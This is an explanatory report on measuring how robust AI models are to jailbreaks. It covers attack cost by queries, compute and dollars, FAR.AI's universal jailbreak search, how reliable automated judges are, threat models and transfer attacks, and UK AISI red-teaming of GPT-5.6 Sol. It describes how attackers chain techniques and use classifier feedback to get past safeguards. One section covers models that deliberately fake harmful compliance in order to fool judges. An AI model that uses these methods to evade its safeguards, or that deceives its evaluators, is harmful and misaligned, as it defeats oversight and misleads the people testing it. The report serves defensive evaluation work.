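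Jones and colleagues tried this on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that modelled all the scores with a bell curve. Underestimating is the more dangerous error because it makes a developer feel safe.

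These are useful order-of-magnitude estimates, but they assume that deployment will bring the same kinds of queries as the test and that attackers don't adapt to the model. The largest extrapolation Jones and colleagues checked was about a thousandfold. Providers handle billions of queries, so a deployment forecast would go well beyond the tested range.

### Risk against computation

Counting attempts gives each one equal weight, although one GCG step takes far more computation than filling in a template. *Risk Under Pressure* (June 2026) measures effort in arithmetic operations. It estimates one pass through a model as 2 × parameters × tokens, and adds up the estimates for all passes through the target, any attacker model and the judge. It then plots the share of requests on which the attack succeeds against the average computation per request. The main summary figure is the computation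 at which the attack has succeeded on half of the requests.

The experiments covered three attacks on ten open models: GCG, random choice among eight templates, and PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the prompt after each failure. Each attack had at most ten steps. The table shows results for two sizes of one model, with computation measured in trillions of operations.

| Model and attack | Broken within 10 steps | Computation to break half |
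|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters, templates | 99% | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters, templates | 94% | 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters, GCG | 99% | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters, GCG | 73% | 399.7 |

The template attack and GCG look equally dangerous to the smallest model by success rate alone, though GCG needs more than twice the computation. Attacking the larger model with GCG takes 20 times as much computation. The paper presents this as strong protection, but most of the increase comes from measuring effort in computation. The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each GCG step takes about 15 times as much computation, while the number of steps needed rose far less.

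The curves also showed differences that a fixed number of queries had hidden. Within ten steps, template attacks broke 83% of requests on a version of Qwen3-4B trained specifically for safety and 86% on the original, but at every level of computation they had broken fewer on the safety-trained version. Under PAIR, the original was safer at low effort and the safety-trained version was safer at high effort. Safety training made the model more vulnerable to GCG, which broke 67% of requests instead of 36%. Breaking half the requests took about five times as much computation for harassment, the most resistant kind of harm, as for cybercrime, the least resistant.

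The number of computing operations is a good common measure of effort for attackers who run the model themselves. When a provider runs the model and charges attackers per token, the cost in money is more informative.

### FAR.AI's price for a jailbreak

FAR.AI, a non-profit AI safety research group, published such prices in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested how hard it is to find a universal jailbreak, which they define as one that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain. The five domains were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

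They collected 67 known jailbreak techniques. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, 21 add something to it, such as a persona, 17 transform the text or turn it into another medium, and six are follow-up messages. Valid combinations number more than 100 million. The team drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500 from the same techniques. Each combination then went through three stages, separately for each model and domain:

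1. Try it on eight requests, and keep it if it works on at least four.
2. Try it on 24 new requests, and keep it if it works on at least half.
3. Run it on all 72 requests in the domain, and count it as universal if it works on at least 75%.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Cost per universal jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
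| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

The automatic judge missed about a quarter of the replies that people counted as successful, so the counts are probably too low. Expertise made a large difference on the weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. None of the four models had a universal jailbreak in biology.

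The difference in robustness between the two pairs of models is well supported. If 1.8% of random combinations worked on Claude Fable 5, as they did on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the chance of finding none that worked in 1,000 independent draws would be less than one in ten million. The dollar figures for the stronger pair are much less certain.

### How the $14,200 floor works, and whether it holds

The $58 and $278 are simple averages, the total spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Random search on Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore cost about $5,000 in total. This average has no value when the search finds nothing, so the floor comes from a separate formula for an attacker who needs only one universal jailbreak:

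cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × (combinations tested ÷ working combinations) × a correction for near-duplicates

The attacker screens each combination on eight requests and runs a longer test, of 103 requests in total, only on those that pass. The third factor is the average number of combinations the attacker tries before finding one that works. The formula estimates it by dividing the number of combinations tested by the sum of their estimated chances of passing both tests. When nothing works, that sum is zero, so Timm and colleagues replace it with 3, following the rule of three. With 1,000 combinations tested, the attacker would try about 333 on average.

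They read the result as 95% confidence that, if a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker will have to spend at least $14,200 to find it. But the formula gives an average cost, and an individual attacker may spend less. If three combinations in 1,000 work, an attacker has a 26% chance of finding one within 100 tries and a 63% chance within 333 tries, the average number needed.

The floor also depends on how hard the evaluators searched. If they had tested 10,000 random combinations without success, it would be about ten times higher for the same model. The floor is $14,200 for all twelve pairs of model and domain where the search found nothing, including biology on Grok 4.5, although the price per attempt should differ between models. It therefore can't show which of these safeguards is stronger.

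The size of the $14,200 floor is also doubtful. Timm and colleagues also calculate the cost for an attacker who skips the screening and runs all 103 requests on every combination. Screening reduces the typical cost from $925 to $164 for Grok 4.5 and from $3,300 to $393 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the floor is $14,200 with or without it. If nearly every combination fails the screen, as one would expect on the strongest models, an attacker who screens makes 8 attempts per combination instead of 103. By the published formula, that attacker's floor should be about 13 times lower, or about $1,100 if $14,200 is right for the attacker who doesn't screen.

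A rough check with the rule of three gives a similar figure. If a search cost $5,000, as on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found nothing, a search of that size could still be expected to find up to three successes, at about $1,700 each.

These corrections matter for the headline claim that costs differ more than a hundredfold, which compares an average for one pair of models with a floor, calculated by a different formula, for the other. With the screening attacker's formula applied to both pairs and biology left out, a jailbreak cost $102 to $206 on Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A floor of $1,100 for the stronger models would be roughly 2 to 11 times higher. The true gap may be far larger, since a floor puts no upper limit on the cost of a jailbreak, and the pool may not contain one that works on the stronger models.

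The floor also covers only random combinations of the 67 techniques. A search that found no jailbreaks in 1,000 draws can't rule out a success rate of 3 in 1,000, which would mean over 300,000 working jailbreaks among the more than 100 million combinations. A skilled attacker wouldn't draw at random, and the test left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies. The expert's 500 failures on each of the stronger models add useful evidence, but they reflect one person's judgement of what tends to work.

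FAR.AI's announcements differ in how carefully they put this. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) says that an attacker would likely need more than $14,000 to find a jailbreak "in this way", and that this is not a certificate of safety. It also says that $58 bought an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain. This contradicts the report, which gives $58 as the cost of a jailbreak that works in at least one domain and lists none for biology. The press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), puts the cost for the two stronger models "above $14,200 and rising". The search does not support "rising", because it found nothing, and the $14,200 floor would rise only if the evaluators searched further and still found nothing.

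## How reliable is the judgement that an attack succeeded?

FAR.AI's counts and prices for universal jailbreaks depend on an automatic judge that decided whether each reply was a success. A harmful reply is harder to recognise than a changed image label, and both people and programs sometimes make mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore separate the success criterion, which is what the evaluator cares about, from the judge, which approximates it.

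### Two kinds of error

A false positive is a harmless reply that the judge counts as a successful attack, and it makes the model look less robust than it is. A false negative is a harmful reply that the judge counts as a failed attack, and it makes the model look more robust. Precision is the share of the judge's positives that are real successes.

Suppose an attack draws 1,000 replies from a model and 20 of them are harmful.

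| | Judge flags the reply | Judge passes the reply |
|---|---|---|
| 20 harmful replies | 16 true positives | 4 false negatives |
| 980 harmless replies | 49 false positives | 931 true negatives |

The judge is right about 94.7% of the replies, but only 16 of the 65 it flagged are harmful, so its precision is 25%. A judge that flagged nothing would be right 98% of the time. When successful attacks are rare, most of the successes that a highly accurate judge reports can be false positives.

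False positives also add up when an evaluator samples many replies per goal and counts an attack as successful if the judge flags any of them. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless replies, and the model never gives a harmful one. With 1,000 independent replies per goal, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.999^1000, so the evaluator would report a success rate of about 63%. With ten replies per goal, the false success rate would be about 1%.

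Sampling more replies per request makes a judge's false positives matter more and its false negatives matter less. If a model gives three harmful replies to a request, a judge that misses 24% of harmful replies will miss all three only about 1% of the time, provided its errors are independent. Success rates measured with many attempts per request therefore tend to be too high, while those measured with a single attempt are more likely to be too low.

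### The 2026 audit

The largest check against human labels is *A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026). The audit team took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and ran five attacks on four open models, from Gemma 3 1B to Qwen3 32B. The attacks were plain requests, both the original GCG and the version that scores the model's replies, PAIR, and Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 random variations of a request. People rated 6,642 replies from 1 to 5 on whether the model had complied, regardless of whether its information was correct, and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The team compared these labels with the verdicts of four widely used judges.

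Developers usually validate a judge on one collection of replies and then use it on others. The team looked at three ways in which the replies can differ:

- Attack shift: an attack can distort a model's writing, so its replies don't look like the ones the judge learned from.
- Model shift: each model has its own style, and a judge tested on one may do worse on another.
- Data shift: some kinds of harm, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to recognise than others.

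On a sample split evenly between harmful and harmless replies, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. The HarmBench classifier correctly labelled 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to plain requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's. Changing the threshold for labelling a reply harmful did not solve the problem, and neither did combining judges, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same verdict and it differed from the human one.

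The judge's errors changed which attack looked strongest. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate, but it had the lowest after the team multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision on that attack's replies. This correction is rough because precision is measured per reply and success per goal. It is right if each goal counted as broken has a single flagged reply. If Best-of-N had several flagged replies for the same goal, the chance that at least one was a real success would be higher, and the correction would understate its success rate. The correction also doesn't account for successes that the judge missed.

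The team labelled only replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged, because most attempts end in an obvious refusal and labelling those would have used up the budget. The audit therefore can't measure how many successes StrongREJECT missed. It also overstates how often judges err on replies in general, because it left out the easy cases. In the made-up example above, it would have covered only the 65 flagged replies.

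The published labels are split into 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless replies, but the percentages beside those counts are reversed, at 78% and 22%. The counts are probably right, because the team also notes that high ratings were rarer than low ones. If so, only about 22% of the replies that StrongREJECT flagged were harmful.

Judges have done much better in other tests. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled replies. The best, JADES, splits the harmful request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. The HarmBench classifier, which did badly in the audit, agreed on 88.3% of the first set.

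The choice of replies probably explains most of this difference. Mu's first set includes refusals, which are easy to judge, while the audit kept only replies that one judge had already marked as successes. A judge can do well on ordinary replies and close to chance on replies selected this way. Results on Mu's second set, which leaves out refusals, also support this explanation. A judge prompted for a single overall verdict reached 85.5% accuracy on that set, but its precision was 64.7%. Only 73 of the 330 replies were successes, so labelling every reply a failure would have given 78% accuracy.

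### FAR.AI's evaluator

Timm and colleagues built a judge that errs mostly in the other direction. It uses GPT-5.4-mini to score each reply on whether it complies, whether it answers the attacker's actual request, and how much of a checklist of harmful content it contains. A reply counts as a success only if it passes all three tests. Members of the team labelled 600 replies by hand, then re-read the 84 where their label differed from the judge's, without seeing either label. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless replies and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones.

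The false positives hardly affect FAR.AI's counts of universal jailbreaks. Each technique gets one reply to each of 72 requests and must succeed on at least 54. At a false positive rate of 2.3%, a technique that never works would get fewer than two false successes on average. If the rule had required only one success in 100 tries at a single request, the same judge would have passed such a technique about 90% of the time.

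The false negatives matter much more. A technique that actually works on 75% of requests would average about 58% with this judge and fail the test. To reach the 75% average needed to pass, it would have to work on about 98%. In biology the judge missed 33% of harmful replies, so a technique that worked on every request would average only 67%. These misses may be part of the reason no universal biology jailbreaks were found on the four main models. But the miss rate can't be the same for every technique, because an expert's combinations passed the biology test on an older model, Grok 4.3.

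There is less evidence for the more robust models, but it is more reassuring. The team labelled 200 randomly chosen replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found no real successes, so the judge's miss rate could not be measured. The judge wrongly flagged two of the replies. From the other 198, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1.5% on the share of unflagged replies from these models that are missed successes. But FAR.AI's main results are for later models, and there could still be a rare technique whose successes the judge regularly misses.

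### Does a jailbroken model give good answers?

FAR.AI's labellers checked whether a reply was specific enough for an expert to assess, but not whether it was correct. A reply that complies fully can still be useless to an attacker if it is wrong.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this with questions whose answers are easy to check. They made models refuse mathematics or biology questions, by instruction or by training, and then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get answers. In another version, they reworded school mathematics problems to be about weapons or drugs, so that a model's existing safety training made it refuse. The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's original accuracy that is lost:

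tax = (accuracy without the jailbreak − accuracy of the jailbroken answers) / accuracy without the jailbreak

Refusals don't count in the second figure, so the tax is separate from the success rate. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of the school problems. PAIR had a tax of 91%, which cut accuracy to about 8%. Fine-tuning and filling the prompt with example answers had almost no tax. A jailbreak's success rate did not predict its tax, and the largest Llama model did no better than the smaller ones.

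That last finding has not held up for newer models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with five sets of harmless biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. Most of the jailbreaks disguise the request in a code, which the weaker models often failed to decode. The two studies also used different attacks. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates, which keep the question intact, whereas a rewriting attack such as PAIR may lose information that even a capable model can't recover.

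Opus 4.6 lost only 2% of its accuracy under the strongest attack Zhu and colleagues tested, an automated search called Boundary Point Jailbreaking. The attack got past Anthropic's safety classifiers 92–100% of the time on the three models that had them. Zhu and colleagues concluded that developers should not count on jailbreaks to make a model less capable. Their evidence comes from one family of models, however, and most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past current classifiers. Accuracy also fell more on questions that need more reasoning, and in a small test on a task for an AI agent the average loss was 40%. Readers can adjust a success rate for lost ability only if someone has measured the loss for that model, attack and kind of task.

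### Harmful-sounding answers that are false

Some models deliberately give wrong answers to harmful requests. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) gave more than 80 models harmful requests and three options: refuse, comply, or pretend to comply with an answer that would not work. Some models often pretended, while others, such as GPT-5, almost never did. The team found no clear cause for this variation, and models from the same family could differ sharply.

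Eight judges then assessed fake answers that the models had been told to write. The fakes fooled all of them, including StrongREJECT, which is designed to separate real help from empty compliance. More capable models wrote more convincing fakes.

If the evaluator wants to know whether an attacker got real help, a faked answer that the judge counts as a success is a false positive. Faked answers can also mislead the attack itself, because an attack that optimises a judge's score could stop at them without looking for real ones. When Qwen3-32B was told to fake its answers and then attacked with GCG, the HarmBench judge soon marked replies as successes. A probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations) classified 96% of those replies as dishonest.

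The probe flagged over 99% of the fake answers from three open models and fewer than 5% of ordinary replies. On mathematics problems, where the team could check which answers were wrong, the probe worked well on large models and poorly on small ones. It also needs access to the model's activations, which outside evaluators of commercial models rarely have. Panfilov and colleagues mostly asked models for the fakes or offered them as an option, so their results don't show how often fakes inflate ordinary jailbreak scores. They advise against training models to give fake answers, because the behaviour could spread to other situations and attackers might learn to get around it.

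### Correcting a reported rate

The audit team recommends collecting several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first. If the judge's precision is 30% and its errors are independent, the chance that the model really failed at least once is 30% with one flagged reply, 83% with five and 97% with ten. If the judge makes the same mistake on similar replies, ten are little better than one. Reading the flagged replies avoids this problem, and Nasr and colleagues did so for every successful attack on the twelve defences they tested.

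For attacks on agents, evaluators can often check what the agent did. In *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), human reviewers compared judges' verdicts with records of the agents' actions. The reviewers agreed with one judge on 94% of the sampled cases and with another on 98%. Every error was a false positive, a verdict of success for an attack that had not had the required effect.

Where reading everything would take too long, an evaluator can correct the rate with a smaller labelled sample. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that dates from 1978:

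true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless replies that it passes. FAR.AI's judge has a sensitivity of 0.764 and a specificity of 0.977. After correction for the judge's errors, a judged rate of 50% per reply becomes 64%, and a judged rate of 5% becomes 3.6%. This judge overstates rates below about 9% and understates higher ones.

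The formula needs labels for replies that the judge passed as well as for those it flagged, so the audit's labels are not enough to use it for StrongREJECT. It is also unreliable when the judge is close to chance, because the denominator is then close to zero and a small error in the labels greatly changes the result. Finally, it assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the labelled sample as on the replies being tested, but the audit found that they vary between models and attacks. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises evaluators who compare models to check whether the judge is equally accurate on each, and to publish the size of the labelled sample.

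When an attack appears to have failed, the replies to read are those the judge marked harmless. If the evaluator reads a random 300 of them and finds none harmful, the share of missed successes is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. With 1,000 attempts at each goal, the judge could still have missed an average of about ten successes per goal.

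## How far does a result hold outside its threat model?

Even if the judge makes no mistakes, an attack result applies only to the attacker the evaluator assumed. Real attackers may change the input in other ways, know more or less about the system, or interact with it for longer.

Some results carry over to other threat models. An attack that works under tight restrictions also works under looser ones, because the attacker can ignore the extra options. If an attacker with many options searches well and fails, an attacker with only some of those options would fail too. But a restricted attacker's failure doesn't show whether an attacker with more options, or different ones, would fail.

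### Other norms and larger limits

One model can be more robust than another under one norm and less robust under a different norm. For example, suppose the linear classifier with weights 2, −1 and 3 and a second one with weights 0, 0 and 4 both have a total of 0.9 on the same input. Under an L∞ limit, the attacker moves every feature by the full amount. Under an L1 limit, which caps the sum of all the changes, the attacker does best by putting the whole change into the feature with the largest weight. Under an L2 limit, the best change is proportional to the weights. The table gives the smallest limit at which each attacker reaches the boundary between right and wrong answers.

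| Limit on | Weights 2, −1, 3 | Weights 0, 0, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single change (L∞) | 0.150 | 0.225 |
| Straight-line distance (L2) | 0.241 | 0.225 |
| Sum of all changes (L1) | 0.300 | 0.225 |

Training against L∞ changes of 0.2 would favour the second classifier, which withstands them, but would make the model easier to break under the other two limits.

The permitted sets for images differ even more. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values. An L∞ limit of 4/255 lets the attacker change every value by four brightness levels, for an L2 distance of about 6.1. An L2 limit of 2.0 rules that out but allows four values to go from black to full brightness, and an L1 limit of 75 allows 75 values to do so. None of the three sets contains another.

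*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) uses these limits in a benchmark of 40 pretrained image networks. It trained every network against L∞ attacks only, using two training losses and three ways of updating the parameters, then tested each one under all three norms and eleven common corruptions, such as blur, snow and JPEG compression. How well robustness carried over varied widely with the design. Convolutional networks first trained on large labelled datasets often did best, despite growing interest in attention-based designs. A reader therefore can't use a standard correction to convert an L∞ result into an L2 result, and needs a separate measurement.

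Changing only the size of the limit can matter just as much. Crawford and colleagues' adversarially trained network, for example, lost nearly all its robust accuracy when the limit rose from 8/255 to 32/255. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that networks trained for one limit degrade substantially when tested at another. It proposes a single network that takes the expected limit as an extra input, and reports that this network still performs well when the expected limit is wrong.

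### Shifts, rotations and rewording

Norm limits also exclude changes that people barely notice. Suppose a 32-by-32-pixel photograph has a straight vertical edge between a dark area with values of 0.1 and a light area with values of 0.9. Shifting the picture sideways by one pixel changes every value along that edge by 0.8, or 204 brightness levels, when the usual limit is eight levels. The L2 change is about 7.8, against a typical limit of 0.5. An attack that stayed within either limit would not have tested the shifted picture. For the same reason, Cullen and colleagues expect norm-based certificates to miss rotations and shifts.

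An attack doesn't test changes outside its permitted set, but the model may still withstand them. Yu, Xu and Ghamisi (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*, tested six models that compare two satellite images of the same place and label how the land cover changed. Random shifts of up to one pixel lowered the models' main score by 1.4% to 3.2%, while PGD, which could change pixel values by at most two brightness levels, lowered it by 85% to 90%. An attacker who picked the worst shift might lower the score more than random shifts did, and the study does not treat its random shifts as evidence of robustness to natural changes.

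Rewording raises the same problem for text because no list can include every paraphrase. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari flipped the predictions on more sentences as they tried more paraphrases. How well a language model defence works can also depend on the form of the attack. Circuit breakers, for example, held up much better against one search over arbitrary tokens than against a search over readable prompts.

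### Attacks borrowed from another model

Developers sometimes say that a model is safe in practice because outsiders can't see its parameters. An outsider can still attack through a substitute:

1. Train or download a model that does the same job as the target.
2. Run a white-box attack on this substitute.
3. Send the resulting input to the target.

A transfer attack, which is built on a substitute model and then used on the target, can work because models trained on similar data often learn similar features. It can fail when the two models give a feature weights of opposite sign. Suppose the target is a linear classifier with weights 2, −1 and 3, the input's total is 0.9, and the attacker can change each feature by at most 0.2. If the substitute has weights 1, 1 and 2, the best attack on it lowers all three features by 0.2. On the target, this lowers the total by 0.8, to 0.1, which is still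 positive, so the answer stays correct.

The defender might then report that the target resists black-box attack, even though the substitute had the wrong sign on only one weight. An attacker who can see the target's total needs only four queries to work out its weights, one with the original input and one with each of the three features raised slightly. The attacker then lowers the first and third features and raises the second, which brings the total to −0.3.

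Yu, Xu and Ghamisi measured transfer between every pair of their six models. PGD lowered a model's score by 88.11% on average when it used that model's own gradients, and by 4.43% when it used another model's. The strongest transfer, 26.59%, was between two models with the same type of encoder, the part of the network that first processes the images.

The 4.43% average understates what an attacker with several substitutes could do. Taking the best of the five substitutes for each target raises the average to about 11%. That is still low, but the attacks were basic. Yu, Xu and Ghamisi did not try to build better substitutes, use losses designed for transfer, or query the target, and they warn against reading their result as black-box security. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) trained 36 image models and found that attacks made on adversarially trained substitutes transferred significantly better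 than attacks made on ordinary ones, which suggests one way to strengthen the attacks.

A successful transfer attack proves that the target is vulnerable to an attacker who has never seen its parameters. If the attack fails, that is evidence of robustness only against attackers who use the same substitute model and learn nothing from the target's outputs. To support a claim of black-box security, an evaluator also needs to run attacks that query the target and report how many queries they used.

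### One message or a long task

In FAR.AI's tests, Timm and colleagues sent each attack as a single chat message, sometimes with scripted follow-ups, and scored the text of the reply. They did not give the models multi-step tasks to carry out as agents.

A jailbreak must be more reliable to complete a long task than to get a single answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on that family of models, states that serious misuse in cybersecurity takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and that the effort would rise steeply for an attacker who needed a separate jailbreak for each turn. Suppose a jailbreak has the same independent chance of working on each turn, and a single refusal ends the task. At 99% per turn, the attacker gets through 100 turns 37% of the time. At 90%, the chance is about 1 in 38,000. A jailbreak that only just met FAR.AI's bar, success on 75% of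 requests, would be nearly useless for such a task. In practice an attacker can often rephrase a refused request and continue, so the real drop in success is probably smaller.

Longer interaction also helps attackers, because they can learn from each reply. Timm and colleagues left out every method that searches against the live model, because running such searches for all their requests would have taken too many resources. They note that these methods can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop improving.

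OpenAI's tests show how much a result can depend on whether the attack is fixed in advance. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, scored 1.000 against known prompt injections hidden in connected services, and 0.910 against stronger versions aimed at search and function calls. OpenAI also spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, and tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks for AI agents. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0%, which fell to 0% after OpenAI changed the safeguards.

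That 0% comes from a static test, because OpenAI had already seen the attack and changed the safeguards to stop it. The test doesn't measure how well a new search would do against the changed safeguards.

### Do these attackers exist?

Some researchers doubt that formal threat models describe real attackers. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that most papers on defences studied abstract games unrelated to any specific security problem. A spammer, for instance, can write any message that sells the product, and has no reason to make invisible changes to a given email. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, pointed to evidence that attackers use simple tactics, and asked for threat models that take the attacker's costs into account.

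The usual defense of worst-case tests, that only they avoid guessing what attackers will do, is convincing for the attacker's knowledge but much less so for the permitted changes. A thorough white-box test also covers every less informed attacker, so the evaluator doesn't have to guess what will leak. But someone has to choose which changes to permit. A worst-case search under an L∞ limit of 8/255 covers only changes within that limit, which leaves out shifting the image by one pixel.

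Cullen and colleagues explain that norm limits remain popular partly because they suit many kinds of system, make attacks easy to build and roughly match what people notice. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes replacing them with a model of how the data vary, and training networks against the changes this model generates. This makes the robustness more realistic, but it depends on how well the model captures real conditions.

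A worst-case test can also make a useful defence look worthless. Most filters against prompt injection fail against adaptive attacks but may still be worth having against casual attackers. A developer who mainly faces casual attackers would learn more from a test that uses the kinds of attacks they would try.

A case from July 2025 partly supports both sides. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. The testers found two security flaws and at first thought them useless, because the product's design blocked any way of exploiting them. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the chain worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user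 on other websites. A test limited to the model's replies, or to ordinary software flaws, would have missed it. The sceptics are right that attackers don't keep to researchers' categories, but this attack was complex, and testers found it by looking for the worst they could do.

### Two tests of GPT-5.6 Sol

In July 2026, FAR.AI reported that it had found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol. That same month, OpenAI's system card for the model reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain in every round of testing so far.

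| | FAR.AI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Week of 13 July, after the launch | Several rounds before the launch on 9 July |
| What the testers could see | The model's replies | Also the safety monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the policy, and the classifiers' verdicts in real time |
| Attacks | 1,500 combinations prepared in advance | Jailbreaks developed against the system, often within hours |
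| Task | Written replies to harmful requests in five domains, including cyber | Cyber misuse, including long agent tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits |
| Universal jailbreaks found | None | At least one in every round |

The card does not give the number of rounds or the exact number of hours. It does report that the jailbreaks appeared to preserve the model's abilities on public tests of offensive cybersecurity.

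The same thing had happened with the previous model, GPT-5.5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in it, but the news site The Decoder reports that the UK institute developed one in six hours and that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step agent tasks.

Several differences between the tests could each explain the contrast. The institute's testers could adapt their attacks, while FAR.AI's attacks were fixed. FAR.AI also tested a later version of the safeguards, after OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks that the institute reported. Finally, FAR.AI's definition of a universal jailbreak set a fixed success rate, while OpenAI describes one more loosely, as a jailbreak that works across many prohibited requests without redesign.

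OpenAI stresses in the card that real attackers would not have the live feedback from the classifiers. OpenAI gave similar access to four private testing organisations, and says this access let them probe likely weak points far more systematically than ordinary use of the product would.

The number of attempts an attack needs can depend heavily on what the attacker learns from each failure. Suppose a jailbreak must get past three checks, and there are ten tricks to try against each, only one of which works. An attacker who learns only that an attempt failed may have to try all 1,000 combinations, and needs about 500 attempts on average. An attacker who sees which check stopped each attempt can solve the checks one at a time, and needs at most 28 attempts and about 15 on average. On the real product, hundreds of blocked attempts could also lead OpenAI to review or suspend the attacker's account.

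OpenAI's point about access is therefore a good reason to expect outsiders to need more than a few hours, but a weaker reason to expect them to fail. The extra access helps someone find a jailbreak, but anyone who has the finished jailbreak can use it without that access until the safeguards change. Nobody has published how much longer the search takes without the feedback. The attackers in OpenAI's threat model include mid-tier nation states and organised criminals, who could spend weeks searching. Some methods also search for jailbreaks from outside, and one of them, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, got past Anthropic's classifiers.

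The testers' experience may matter as much as their access. They had attacked the previous model's safeguards, so the hours they spent on a new jailbreak don't account for what they had already learned. An ordinary attacker would start with less experience, but once one skilled person publishes a jailbreak, others can use it without that experience.

In FAR.AI's test, two competing models failed many times, so someone who reuses known techniques without adapting them should find OpenAI's model much harder to break than those two. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* warns that a skilled attacker who learns from what works could probably find far more ways in. The result can't rule out a universal jailbreak, and the institute's findings make it likely that one exists.

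The institute's result shows that every version of the cyber safeguards it tested had at least one universal jailbreak that skilled testers with this access could find. OpenAI fixed the specific jailbreaks after each report, but the institute found more in the next round and expects further testing to find similar ones. The result doesn't show that any reported jailbreak still worked at launch, or how long an ordinary attacker would need to find one. The card's account of the institute's work mentions successes only in the cyber domain, so it is no evidence that the biology safeguards are weak.

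If the institute had found nothing, its result would have been much stronger evidence of robustness than FAR.AI's, because its testers had more information and could adapt. But they succeeded, and success with this access is weaker evidence about what ordinary attackers can do than the same success without it.

Both results also apply to safeguards that OpenAI has since replaced. OpenAI states in its safety overview for the successor, GPT-6 Astra, that the model is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks. But robustness doesn't always rise from one version to the next. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's card for the November 2026 models, where the company reports regressions in jailbreak resistance that led it to adjust what the models refuse.

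## What can a developer conclude about a system in use?

A developer whose model withstands testing usually wants to conclude that the product is safe enough to offer to the public. That conclusion depends on several inferences, each of which needs its own evidence.

| To conclude that … | the developer needs evidence that … |
|---|---|
| the model resists attack | the attack was strong enough to find a weakness if there was one |
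| the product resists attack | the test covered the filters, monitors and access rules around the model |
| the released product resists attack | it behaves as the tested version did |
| real attackers will fail | they will bring less skill, effort or information than the testers did |
| the remaining risk is acceptable | successful attacks will do little harm, by a standard set beforehand |

A strong adaptive attack can support the first conclusion but is little help with the others.

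### The model and the product around it

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Because their safeguards differ, no single attack success rate could describe both products.

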